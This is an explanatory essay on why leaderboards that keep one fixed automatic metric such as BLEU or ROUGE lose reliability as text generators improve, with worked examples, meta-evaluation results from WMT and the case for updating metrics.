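# Why leaderboards with one fixed automatic metric fail as text generators improve, and the changing-metric designs proposed instead

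## How a leaderboard scores generated text

A leaderboard for generated text is a public table that ranks computer systems, called *generators*, by how well they do one task, such as translating news articles, summarizing them or captioning photographs. The organizers publish a set of test inputs, and each team runs its generator on them and submits the output. A program called a *metric* scores the output, and the table sorts the generators by score. The organizers usually choose the metric before the first entry arrives and keep it. The usual choices have been BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summarization, two formulas from the early 2000s that count how many words and phrases the output shares with a text that a person wrote for the same input.

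Open-ended text is hard to score because, unlike a multiple-choice question, an input can have many good outputs. A dozen competent translators may well translate the same sentence in a dozen different ways, all of them good, and an article has even more acceptable summaries than a sentence has translations. Researchers therefore use the opinions of people who read the outputs as the standard.

That opinion is slow and expensive to collect. According to *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), even a simple manual evaluation at the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly comparison of summarization systems, takes more than 3,000 hours of work. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that Microsoft compares two to four translation systems by translating a sample of about 500 sentences with each system and paying bilingual raters to score the results, at roughly 200 sentences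 per rater. A team that trains a new version of its model every day can't wait for this. A metric scores the same outputs quickly and almost for free, so teams use it in place of raters.

### BLEU on one sentence

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, compares an output with one or more *references*, which are human-written outputs for the same input. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes a precision, which is the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a reference.

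Take an invented case. The reference translation is "The committee will publish its report on Friday morning", and a generator produces "The committee will publish the report on Friday". The output has eight words, and seven of them match. (The word "the" occurs twice in the output but only once in the reference, so BLEU counts it once. This rule, called clipping, stops a generator from earning points by repeating a common word.) Of the seven two-word runs in the output, five occur in the reference. Of the six three-word runs, three do, and of the five four-word runs only "the committee will publish" does. BLEU combines the four precisions by their geometric mean:

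$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\times\tfrac{5}{7}\times\tfrac{3}{6}\times\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\tfrac{1}{16}\right)^{1/4} = 0.5$$

Precision alone would favor very short outputs, because a generator could score well by translating only the words it was most likely to get right. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty. If the output has c words and the reference has r words, the penalty is 1 when c is at least r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. In this example, the penalty is exp(1 − 9/8), or about 0.88, and the final score is 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100 and report 44.

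Here are two more outputs for the same reference.

| Output | 1-word | 2-word | 3-word | 4-word | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee will publish the report on Friday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| On Friday morning the panel will release its findings | 6/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 1 | 0 |
| The committee will not publish its report on Friday morning | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 1 | 0.66 |

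Most readers would accept the "panel" sentence as a good translation, and it keeps the word "morning", which the first output drops. Its BLEU score is zero because no four-word run matches, and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. Many implementations use smoothing to soften this. Counting the missing four-word match as half a match raises the score to 0.21, which is still less than half that of the first output. The sentence with "not" scores highest, although it reverses the meaning.

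BLEU was never meant for single sentences. It pools n-gram counts over a whole test set, often a thousand sentences or more, so much of the effect of chance differences in wording averages out. It was also designed for several references per input, which would give a rewording more chances to match. However, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) note in *Tangled up in BLEU* that researchers in recent years had used only one. Pooling also doesn't correct for systematic differences. If one generator habitually rephrases and another stays close to the likely wording of a reference, the first keeps losing points, however good its translations are.

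### Other kinds of metric

ROUGE applies the same idea to summaries, but its basic version divides the matches by the number of n-grams in the references, whereas BLEU divides by the number in the output. ROUGE therefore measures recall, or how much of the human summary's wording appears in the generated one. Lin defined several variants. One of his examples has the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both share one two-word run with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2, which counts two-word runs, gives them the same score. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5.

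Later metrics try to compare meanings instead of spellings. A pretrained language model can turn a word or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. BERTScore matches the words of the output to those of the reference by the similarity of their embeddings, so an output that uses "release" can earn credit when the reference uses "publish".

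Learned metrics are trained on past human ratings. BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) takes a reference and an output and predicts the rating a person would give. Because human ratings were scarce, Sellam and colleagues first trained the model on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs, made by rewording or damaging sentences from Wikipedia, and then on the real ratings. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also takes the original sentence. A multilingual language model turns each of the three texts into an embedding, and a smaller network compares the embeddings and predicts a score. In the main version, training adjusts the whole model to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and human scores.

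Metrics built on neural models are more flexible than BLEU but harder to inspect. When a BLEU score looks odd, anyone can list the n-grams that caused it. Kocmi and colleagues point out that a neural metric is a black box and may carry biases from its training data that are hard to diagnose.

A *referenceless* metric, also called a quality estimation metric, scores the output by comparing it only with the input. One version of COMET does this by leaving out the reference. This saves the cost of hiring translators to write references, and the score doesn't depend on one person's choice of words.

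The newest kind of metric is the *LLM judge*, a general-purpose large language model prompted to rate an output or compare two. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) evaluates translation systems every year and runs a parallel competition for metrics. For the 2025 edition, the organizers gave the same prompt to twelve such models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, with no worked examples or extra training (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

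### Testing a metric against people

Researchers usually decide which of the many available metrics to trust through *meta-evaluation*. They collect human ratings for the outputs of several generators, run each metric on the same outputs, and measure how well its scores agree with the human ratings.

The ratings mostly come from two protocols. In *direct assessment*, a rater gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. In *MQM* (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark every error and its severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. At WMT in 2025, the formula generally deducted one point for a minor error and five for a major one. In a newer hybrid, *error span annotation* (ESA), raters mark the errors and then set an overall score from 0 to 100 themselves. In meta-evaluation, researchers treat the resulting ratings as the truth, although raters can be careless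 and disagree.

Suppose that raters and a metric have scored five translation generators, with these invented averages:

| Generator | Human score | Metric score | Human rank | Metric rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 40 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 82 | 43 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 80 | 41 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 78 | 42 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 56 | 24 | 5 | 5 |

The two columns of scores use different scales, which doesn't matter. What matters is whether they rise and fall together, and the usual measure of that is Pearson's correlation coefficient r. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. To compute it, take each generator's distance from the average of its column. The human scores average 76, so the distances are 8, 6, 4, 2 and −20. The metric scores average 38, which gives 2, 5, 3, 4 and −14. Multiply the distances in pairs, add up the products, and divide by a term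 that removes the scale:

$$r = \frac{8\cdot 2 + 6\cdot 5 + 4\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 4 + (-20)(-14)}{\sqrt{520 \times 250}} = \frac{346}{360.6} \approx 0.96$$

Here 520 and 250 are the sums of the squared distances in each column. A leaderboard that used this metric would put B first and A, the raters' favorite, fourth, despite the high correlation of 0.96.

Another measure, *pairwise accuracy*, reveals the problem. It is the share of generator pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order. Kocmi and colleagues proposed it, arguing that people mostly use metrics to choose the better of two systems. Five generators make ten pairs. The metric agrees with the raters on the four pairs that include E, on B against C, and on B against D. It gets the other four wrong, so its accuracy is 6 out of 10, while random guessing would average 5.

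The high correlation comes almost entirely from E, which is so much worse than the rest that any sensible metric would score it lower. Without E, the correlation among the remaining four falls to −0.40 and the accuracy to 2 out of 6. Mathur and colleagues found the same effect in real data. In the English–German results of WMT 2019, a referenceless metric called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores over all 22 systems, but −0.01 when two outliers were removed.

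Pairwise accuracy counts every pair alike, which is a weakness. The raters' two-point preference for A over B may be noise, in which case reversing it is hardly an error. Kocmi and colleagues therefore also computed accuracy on only the pairs where the human difference was statistically significant. Over all 3,344 pairs in their collection, COMET agreed with the raters 83.4% of the time, its referenceless version 83.2% and BLEU 74.6%. On the 1,717 pairs with a significant difference, COMET reached 96.5% and BLEU 88.2%. WMT has since moved to *soft* pairwise accuracy, which is highest when a metric's scores separate two systems about as confidently as the human scores do.

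All of these figures are at the *system level*, meaning they compare whole generators by their overall scores. *Segment-level* agreement concerns single outputs, usually a sentence or a paragraph each. For example, it measures how often a metric scores the translation that raters preferred above another translation of the same sentence. This is a harder test because a metric can misjudge many sentences and still rank the generators correctly if its errors cancel out in the average.

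A metric can also do well at one level and badly at the other. At WMT in 2025, on the language pairs with references, GPT-4.1 as a metric shared first place at the system level but was in the eighteenth rank group at the segment level. The much simpler chrF, a relative of BLEU that counts runs of characters instead of words, was in the fourth group at the system level and the second at the segment level. Lavie and colleagues were surprised that such simple metrics did so well at the segment level and could not fully explain it, though they noted that the texts were harder and longer than in earlier years. System-level scores decide a leaderboard's ranking, while segment-level scores matter more to someone who wants to know which translations to fix.

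At either level, the result describes how well a metric agreed with people on one set of generators. Lin, for instance, tested ROUGE on systems from the Document Understanding Conference between 2001 and 2003, including twelve that summarized single documents in 2001. A leaderboard that adopts a metric on such evidence and keeps it for years relies on the agreement carrying over to generators built after the test. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bidimensional Leaderboards* that, for text generation, it is too strong to assume that a metric fixed in advance can score systems reliably over time.

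Learned metrics depend on old human ratings for both training and testing. Sellam and colleagues raised the problem with this when they introduced BLEURT. Because generators improve, a metric trained on ratings of 2015 systems may fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019.

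## The case for keeping one fixed metric

People who want to keep an old metric value it because everyone uses the same one, and they rarely argue that it is the best measure of quality. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, makes this case for BLEU, noting that it works for any language and is easy to compute, and that until recently nearly every translation paper reported it, so the old scores form a record of the field's progress. Kasai and colleagues, who want to change the practice, similarly think that researchers stay with BLEU and ROUGE mainly because they value consistency and accessibility over long periods.

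A metric is more accessible when it needs little computing power. BLEU only counts words, so it runs quickly on any laptop, whereas COMET has to run a neural network on every sentence. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) timed COMET on English–German translations from WMT 2023. It took under two minutes on a graphics card but 38 minutes on an ordinary processor.

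A fixed metric also prevents teams from choosing whichever metric favors their own generator. Suppose two generators are equally good, and one team can pick any of five metrics after seeing all the scores. If each metric independently has an even chance of favoring either generator, the team's own generator wins on at least one of them with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Real metrics tend to make similar mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but still above the 50% that a single agreed metric allows. In 2021, Kocmi and colleagues considered having each research group commit to a different main metric, so that the flaws of one metric wouldn't influence the whole field. They decided against it because they feared "metric-hacking", in which groups pick whichever metric confirms their results.

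### SacreBLEU and its signatures

Scores from different papers are comparable only if the same output always gets the same score, and for years this wasn't true of BLEU. Post (2018) pointed out in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that BLEU has several settings and that papers often didn't report them. The most troublesome setting was tokenization, which splits text into words before n-grams are counted. A program can treat "rich-text" as one word or split it, which changes the n-grams and how many of them match.

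Post scored one system's German–English output from WMT 2017 after processing the text in several common ways, and the scores ranged from 31.2 to 33.0. The 1.8-point gap is larger than many of the improvements that papers report. The number of references mattered even more. The same system's English–Finnish output scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Two versions of the WMT 2014 English–German test set were also in circulation, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, so papers that named the same test set could be using different data.

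Post's remedy was a program called SacreBLEU. It downloads the references itself, so users never handle them, applies the same tokenization as WMT, and prints a short signature that records the settings. The signature in Post's example describes a case-sensitive score for English-to-German translation on the WMT 2014 test set, computed with one reference, exponential smoothing, WMT's "13a" tokenization (`tok.13a`) and version 1.2.10 of the program. Anyone with the same output can reproduce the score exactly. Post modeled this approach on research in grammatical parsing, where a shared metric and scoring program had kept results comparable for almost thirty years. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which introduces a faster BLEU for use during training, still describes SacreBLEU as the gold standard for published scores.

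Many researchers didn't use the remedy properly. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) found that papers often omitted the signature and often compared BLEU scores without knowing how the other paper had tokenized its text. Researchers had also begun to copy scores from earlier papers, which they rarely did before 2015. Kocmi and colleagues, citing the same survey, report that almost 40% of translation papers did so by 2020. So agreeing on a metric did not by itself make scores comparable. This is less of a problem on a leaderboard, because one organizer can score every entry with the same program.

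### How many papers relied on BLEU and ROUGE

Kasai and colleagues counted the metrics used in translation and summarization papers at ACL and NAACL 2021, two major conferences on language processing. Of the translation papers, 68% used BLEU alone, and only 5% used a recent neural metric such as COMET. In 66% of the summarization papers, ROUGE was the only automatic metric. In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024) reviewed 345 translation papers published from 2020 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, another large conference. All but four reported BLEU, while only 36, about 10%, reported COMET.

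Translation research has since become less reliant on BLEU. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation. The share of translation papers reporting BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, when 39.0% reported COMET. The 61.8% includes every paper that used BLEU, while Kasai's 68% includes only papers that used no other metric, so the similarity of the two figures does not mean that little has changed.

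Yang and colleagues found that researchers typically add newer metrics alongside BLEU and ROUGE rather than replace them, a habit they call "metric inertia". ROUGE and BERTScore are still the two dominant automatic metrics for summaries. Outside translation, the biggest change is the use of LLMs as judges. Across all the text-generation tasks in the survey, the share of papers that used an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

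### The objection to BLEU

Comparable scores are of little use if they rank the wrong system first. In the Microsoft data from 2021, BLEU did this more often than COMET. Kocmi and colleagues found 203 pairs in which raters significantly preferred one system but the other had a higher BLEU score. The median BLEU difference in these pairs was 1.3 points, within the range of one to two points that researchers had commonly trusted.

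Kocmi and colleagues also suspected that BLEU had led Microsoft to reject good systems. The company's developers used BLEU to decide which new models to show to raters, so a model that people would have preferred but that scored lower on BLEU never reached them. This filter should make BLEU look unusually accurate among the pairs of models that pass it, because the cases where it was wrong are missing.

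To look for signs of selection by BLEU, Kocmi and colleagues compared two groups of system pairs, all with a significant difference in human ratings. The first group had 161 pairs, each matching a new Microsoft model with an older one. BLEU's rankings matched the raters' 99.4% of the time, the best result of twelve metrics. The other 246 pairs each matched a Microsoft model with another company's, and BLEU had played no part in the selection. BLEU's agreement with raters there was 90.7%, while COMET's was 98.4%. The team concluded that they had rejected improved models because of BLEU. They rightly call this evidence indirect, since eleven of the twelve metrics scored above 95% on the first group, and those pairs may simply have been easy. A direct test would need human ratings of the rejected models.

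*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger collection of Microsoft ratings to examine how far one can trust a given lead in BLEU. A lead of 2 points matched the raters' preference about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, when different teams had built the two systems. Leaderboards mostly make the second kind of comparison.

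*Stop Using BLEU*, the 2022 results paper from the WMT metrics competition, found that neural metrics such as COMET and BLEURT consistently beat BLEU across domains and tasks, according to a summary by Cavalin and colleagues.

Cavalin and colleagues nevertheless think that BLEU and similar metrics are better than their current reputation. Neural metrics cover only a hundred or so languages, and almost 7,000 others lack enough data even to train a translation system. They also fault BLEU's pooling of counts across sentences, which gives long sentences more weight. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results raised BLEU's correlation with MQM ratings from 0.43 to 0.78 on three language pairs from WMT 2023, compared with 0.92 for COMET. The gain is large, though it comes from only one year's data. But it does little to support keeping BLEU for comparison with past results, because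 averaged scores aren't comparable with pooled ones and only one of the 345 papers in their survey used averaging.

### Would a better fixed metric do?

A leaderboard's organizers could accept all of this, replace BLEU once, and then keep the new metric. Kocmi and colleagues recommended something close to this in 2021. They proposed COMET as everyone's main metric, with chrF as a second check and as a substitute in languages that COMET doesn't cover. This plan still prevents people from choosing a metric after seeing the results. It also addresses much of the objection about accuracy, as the 2024 study by Kocmi and colleagues shows. The table gives each metric's pairwise accuracy in percent. CometKiwi is a relative of COMET that doesn't use reference translations, and xCOMET is a later, larger relative.

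| Metric | All Microsoft pairs (6,530) | Microsoft pairs rated in 2022–2023 (1,843) | WMT 2023 pairs (249) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 70.3 | 61.3 | 81.5 |
| COMET, 2020 model | 80.1 | 73.2 | 86.3 |
| COMET, 2022 model | 78.6 | 71.1 | 84.7 |
| CometKiwi, 2022 model | 81.5 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| xCOMET | 81.4 | 75.3 | 92.8 |

The best argument for a fixed metric that I can construct from this literature is that most of the benefit came from a single switch, from BLEU to the 2020 COMET model. On the Microsoft pairs from 2022 and 2023, a leaderboard that made this switch and then kept the same metric would have gained about 12 points of accuracy and missed about 2 more by refusing every later upgrade. One of those upgrades, the 2022 COMET model, would have lowered accuracy. The argument is weaker on the WMT data, where the 2020 model trails xCOMET by 6.5 points. Almost none of these translation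 systems used a large language model, so the figures are weak evidence about current generators.

Neural metrics are harder to hold fixed than BLEU. Zouhar and colleagues ran the same COMET model under two versions of its software. With the newer version, the score of one system's English–Chinese output fell from 0.911 to 0.862, while its English–German score rose from 0.796 to 0.837. The first change is 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. By the estimate in the 2024 study, a lead of 0.56 points on this COMET model is enough to match the raters' preference 80% of the time, so a software update can change a score by many times more than a real difference in quality does. At least 12% of the papers that Zouhar and colleagues checked didn't state which COMET model they had used. Their remedy, sacreCOMET, copies Post's by printing a signature with the model and software versions.

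Signatures can't fix the model's errors. COMET gave a file of empty lines an average score of 0.335 as an English–German translation, where BLEU would give zero. Ukrainian sentences submitted as Russian translations scored 0.797, close to the 0.853 for the actual Russian translations. An organizer can catch such cases with simple checks, but developers can also tune a system to the metric in subtler ways. At WMT 2024, Unbabel's Tower-70B selected among candidate translations by their metric scores. It led on all the automatic metrics but did less well with human raters.

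Expert advice about which metric to use has also changed quickly. Kocmi and colleagues recommended COMET in 2021 and CometKiwi in 2024, and Yang and colleagues now recommend COMET or a newer rival, MetricX. Even in 2021, Kocmi and colleagues saw no need to keep one metric permanently, since better ones would emerge. The case for a fixed metric therefore supports only a modest policy of using one metric at a time and replacing it openly and seldom.

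### Rescoring old systems

A leaderboard that changes its metric can still compare new systems with old ones if the organizer has kept the old outputs. The organizer can run the new metric on all of them, so that systems from 2018 and 2026 appear in one table under one metric. The comparability argument for a fixed metric therefore holds only when the old outputs are gone. Kocmi and colleagues urged researchers to publish their outputs for this reason, and the leaderboard of Kasai and colleagues stores all outputs and gives each version of its combined metric a signature. BLEU takes so little compute that a leaderboard can still report it in a second column while another metric determines the ranking. Yang and colleagues advise translation researchers to keep BLEU only for comparison with earlier work.

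Rescoring is impossible where only a score was published, and some owners can't share their outputs. Kocmi and colleagues, for example, had to withhold Microsoft's for legal reasons. Researchers also lose their shared sense of what a difference in score means when the metric changes. In a 2024 study, Kocmi and colleagues tried to restore it with a conversion table, in which a lead of 2.34 BLEU points is about as trustworthy as a lead of 0.56 COMET points. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the old intuitions about BLEU were often wrong.

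Deciding when to switch metrics is the harder problem. Rescoring can reorder the leaderboard without any new entry, so an organizer who picks the new metric after seeing its effect on the ranking can favor particular systems, which a fixed metric was supposed to prevent. Storing the systems' outputs doesn't solve this. The organizer would have to publish the rule for replacing the metric before knowing which systems it would favor.

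## The case that a fixed metric loses touch with quality

Critics of fixed metrics claim that a metric can match human judgments when a leaderboard adopts it and diverge from them a few years later, even though the metric itself has not changed. This could happen as generators become closer in quality, write good outputs that differ from the references, and produce kinds of text absent from a learned metric's training data. It could also happen as developers start using the metric to build their generators.

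### Generators get closer together

Suppose that a metric's score for each generator equals the generator's true quality plus random noise that has nothing to do with quality. Let s_q be the standard deviation of quality across the leaderboard, which measures how widely the generators are spread, and let s_e be the standard deviation of the noise. The correlation between score and quality is then

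$$r = \frac{s_q}{\sqrt{s_q^2 + s_e^2}}$$

This follows from the definition of correlation. Because the noise is unrelated to quality, the covariance of score and quality is s_q². Dividing it by the product of the standard deviations of quality (s_q) and the scores (the square root) gives r.

In the table below, the noise stays at 3 points while the spread of quality shrinks. The last column gives the share of generator pairs that the metric ranks correctly, assuming quality and noise are both normally distributed.

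| Spread of quality | Noise | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.32 | 60% |

The metric's estimate of a generator's quality is off by about 3 points in both the top and bottom rows. That error hardly matters when generators differ by 10 points, but it makes the ranking unreliable when they differ by 1.

The collapse of YiSi-2's correlation at WMT 2019 after two outliers were removed is an extreme case of this effect. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) allows a comparison between a language pair whose systems varied widely in quality and one whose systems were closer together. The organizers ranked all systems by AutoRank, a combination of automatic metrics, and then had people rate about 18 systems per language pair. For English–Icelandic,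 the raters' average scores ran from 10.5 to 77.6 out of 100, and AutoRank agreed with the raters on the order of 139 of the 153 pairs of systems, or 91%. For English–Ukrainian, where scores ran only from 79.8 to 90.3, it agreed on 124 of 153, or 81%. The two language pairs also had different raters and partly different systems, so the spread in scores may not explain the whole gap.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, found a larger drop in metric accuracy among top systems. Using human ratings from WMT 2024, they tested how well metrics compared one strong system, Tower-v2, with its rivals in 11 language pairs. MetricX had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.82 against all rivals, but 0.65 against only GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The accuracy of chrF fell from 0.60 to 0.46, when a metric that gave every pair even odds would score at least 0.5.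 The narrow spread in quality among top systems accounts for only part of these drops, because Tower-v2's developers had used a metric to choose its outputs.

### Good outputs differ from the reference

While a generator still makes many errors, its output becomes more similar to the reference mostly because it makes fewer of them. Once it makes few, most of the remaining differences are legitimate choices of wording, but they still lower its score on a reference-based metric. No output can score higher than an exact copy of the reference, even if it is better than the reference.

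System outputs rated better than a human translation are no longer rare. At WMT in 2025, raters scored the human translations alongside the systems' outputs instead of treating them as the standard. Ten systems scored above the human translation for English–Chinese, and of the 15 language pairs with a human translation, only six had it in the winning group. Kocmi and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect the raters' taste in style, and that the human translations had not been edited as a published book would be.

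Kasai and colleagues estimated how much metrics favor machine-made text over human text of equal quality. They fitted a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that also allows for some inputs being easier to score well on than others:

$$\text{metric score} = b_0 \cdot [\text{machine-made}] + b_1 \cdot \text{human rating} + \text{example effect} + \text{noise}$$

The bracket equals 1 for a machine-made output and 0 for a human one. The human rating accounts for real differences in quality, and the example effect accounts for the difficulty of the input, so b₀ is the bonus that the metric gives to machine outputs. Kasai and colleagues rescaled every metric to a standard deviation of 1 to make the bonuses comparable. For Chinese–English, BLEU's b₀ was 0.62. This means that if raters like a machine translation and a human translation of the same sentence equally, BLEU will on average score the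 machine's 0.62 standard deviations higher.

To get these figures, they needed human text that was not itself the reference. For Chinese–English, they had two human translations and scored one against the other. For image captions, they scored one of five human captions against the other four. CIDEr is a word-matching metric for captions. CLIP-S compares the caption with only the image, while RefCLIP-S also uses the references.

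| Task | Word matching | Neural, with reference | Neural, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | BLEU 0.62 | COMET 0.27 | COMET-QE 0.13 |
| English–German | BLEU 0.33 | COMET 0.08 | COMET-QE −0.17 |
| Image captions | CIDEr 0.43 | RefCLIP-S 0.09 | CLIP-S −0.04 |

The bonus shrinks from left to right in every row. It is too small to distinguish from zero for CLIP-S, and COMET-QE, the referenceless version of COMET, slightly favors the human translator for English–German. Kasai and colleagues suggest that people write more varied text than machines do, so a second person's translation is often further from the reference than a machine's.

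The size of the bonus depends heavily on which translator's work is the reference. When Kasai and colleagues swapped the two Chinese–English translators, BLEU's b₀ fell from 0.62 to 0.30 and COMET's from 0.27 to 0.08. Nearly all metrics still favored machines, so the direction of the bias is better established than its size.

Metrics that don't use a reference can also be unfair. One of them, Prism-src, scores a translation by how probable it is under a translation model, and it has the largest bonuses in both translation tasks, 1.13 and 1.46. Such a metric plausibly gives higher scores to text that a translation model would produce.

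Their fourth task, summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, gave mixed results, with a b₀ of 0.33 for ROUGE-L but −0.17 for COMET. The "human summaries" were the highlights published with each article, joined into one text. These often read poorly and sometimes contain web links, so a low or negative b₀ on this task doesn't show that a metric is fair to good human writing.

Kasai and colleagues conclude that leaderboards should update their metrics as generators come to write more like people, because such generators would lose the bonus that metrics give machine-written text. This is reasonable, but the analysis compares machines with people at one point in time and doesn't track a generator as it improves.

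Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tried to fix the references instead of the metric. Human translators tend to carry over the word order and sentence structure of the original, which is called *translationese*. Scoring against such references favors generators that also translate literally. Freitag and colleagues therefore hired linguists to paraphrase the WMT 2019 English–German references as much as possible without changing the meaning. For the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle", the standard German reference follows the English clause by clause, while one paraphrase reads, in effect, that the problems in Harlem's churches are silencing the bells.

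BLEU's ranking of 22 systems agreed more closely with human ratings when it used paraphrases of the standard references instead of the originals. Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs two rankings order alike, rose from 0.72 to 0.79. This means that, on the same outputs, BLEU ordered about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems as the human ratings did.

Raters scored the paraphrases slightly lower for accuracy than the originals, 81.8 against 85.3, so the most accurate reference isn't necessarily the most useful. Adding more references didn't help much, and BLEU with all four available sets, two standard and two paraphrased, reached only 0.75. Freitag and colleagues explain that the paraphrases share few word sequences with any output, so the standard references still supply most of the matches.

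WMT has since moved towards references produced with the help of machines. WMT (2026) announced that any references in that year's metrics competition would be machine translations that people had edited or that a program had selected and reviewed. These are presumably cheaper to produce than translations from scratch, but a metric that compares outputs with them may favor systems similar to the one that produced the original machine translation.

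### Learned metrics meet unfamiliar text

COMET and similar metrics were trained on ratings of particular texts, and they may have learned shortcuts that work only on those texts. Suppose older generators tended to produce clumsy wording and wrong meanings together. A metric trained on their output could predict the ratings fairly well just by detecting clumsy wording. This shortcut would stop working on a newer generator that writes smoothly even when it gets the meaning wrong.

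*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) tests metrics trained on human ratings on a subject absent from their training, biomedical texts. Their agreement with raters dropped substantially more than that of word-matching metrics, and more than that of metrics that use a pretrained language model but no human ratings. The WMT organizers had claimed in 2022 that metrics trained on ratings were robust to changes of subject. The test used a new subject rather than new generators, so it supports the worry about better generators only by analogy.

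A starker failure occurred at WMT in 2025, in the task of translating English into Egyptian Arabic. The table compares ONLINE-B, an anonymous online translation service, with GPT-4.1. The automatic scores come from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). Higher is better in every row.

| Scored by | ONLINE-B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
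| CometKiwi | 0.627 | 0.534 |
| MetricX | −7.1 | −7.8 |
| XCOMET | 0.288 | 0.265 |
| LLM judge (Command A) | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1) | 67.4 | 84.1 |
| Human raters | 1.7 | 77.0 |

All three trained metrics preferred the service that the raters scored near zero. According to the organizers, systems in this task tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect. The input to metrics like CometKiwi usually doesn't specify the target language, so they can't penalize fluent text in the wrong one. The prompt for the LLM judges did specify it, which may be why both judges chose correctly. Both still rated ONLINE-B far more generously than the raters did, who seem to have treated the wrong dialect as an almost complete failure.

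In the same competition, the organizers also applied the metrics to passages of around 100 words, although researchers have mostly tested them on single sentences.

### Developers build generators with the metric

A developer can use a metric to improve a generator as well as to evaluate it. The most direct way is *re-ranking*. The generator produces several candidate translations of a sentence, perhaps 20, and the developer submits the one that a metric scores highest. In *quality-estimation re-ranking*, a referenceless metric scores each candidate against the source sentence.

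*Minimum Bayes risk decoding*, or MBR, makes it possible to use a reference-based metric although no reference exists yet. It treats the candidates as stand-in references for each other. The metric M scores each candidate y against every candidate y′ in the set C, and the developer submits the one with the highest average:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in C}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y' \in C} M(y, y')$$

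This favors a translation that most of the others resemble, as judged by the metric, and avoids odd ones out.

Re-ranking can improve translations, but it raises the metric's score by more than it raises quality. Suppose the metric from the earlier example, with noise of 3 points, is used to rank 20 candidates whose true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points. If both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring candidate will on average score 6.7 points above a typical one, but only about 2.1 points of that will be real quality. The rest is noise, because a candidate often comes first through a lucky error in the metric. A second metric with unrelated errors would show the true gain of 2.1 points, but one that tends to make the same errors would also overstate it.

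Pombal and colleagues call this problem *metric interference* and measured it with a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2 on English–Chinese. They compared MBR over 20 candidates with ordinary decoding, in which the generator writes one translation by choosing the most likely next word at each step. Using COMET to select the translation raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. A lead of that size would normally match the raters' preference more than 90% of the time. Yet BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2 and BLEURT from 72.9 to 72.6, while CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX all improved. We can't tell from these scores whether the translations got better, because the metrics that improved resemble COMET and may share its errors, and BLEU may have fallen only because it penalizes new wording.

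The same thing happened with LLM judges. When Prometheus 2 selected among candidate Chinese–English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. Pombal and colleagues also found that MBR distorted the relationship between COMET and human ratings from WMT 2024.

Metrics can also influence a generator through its training data. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small language model on sets of 80,000 sentence pairs, each selected from a pool of 10 million with a different metric. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data selected with it. This kind of interference is common but did less damage, since filtered data still gave better translations than a random sample according to most of the metrics. In 2025, WMT gave participants CometKiwi scores for its recommended training data, and a larger CometKiwi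 model was one of the five metrics in AutoRank.

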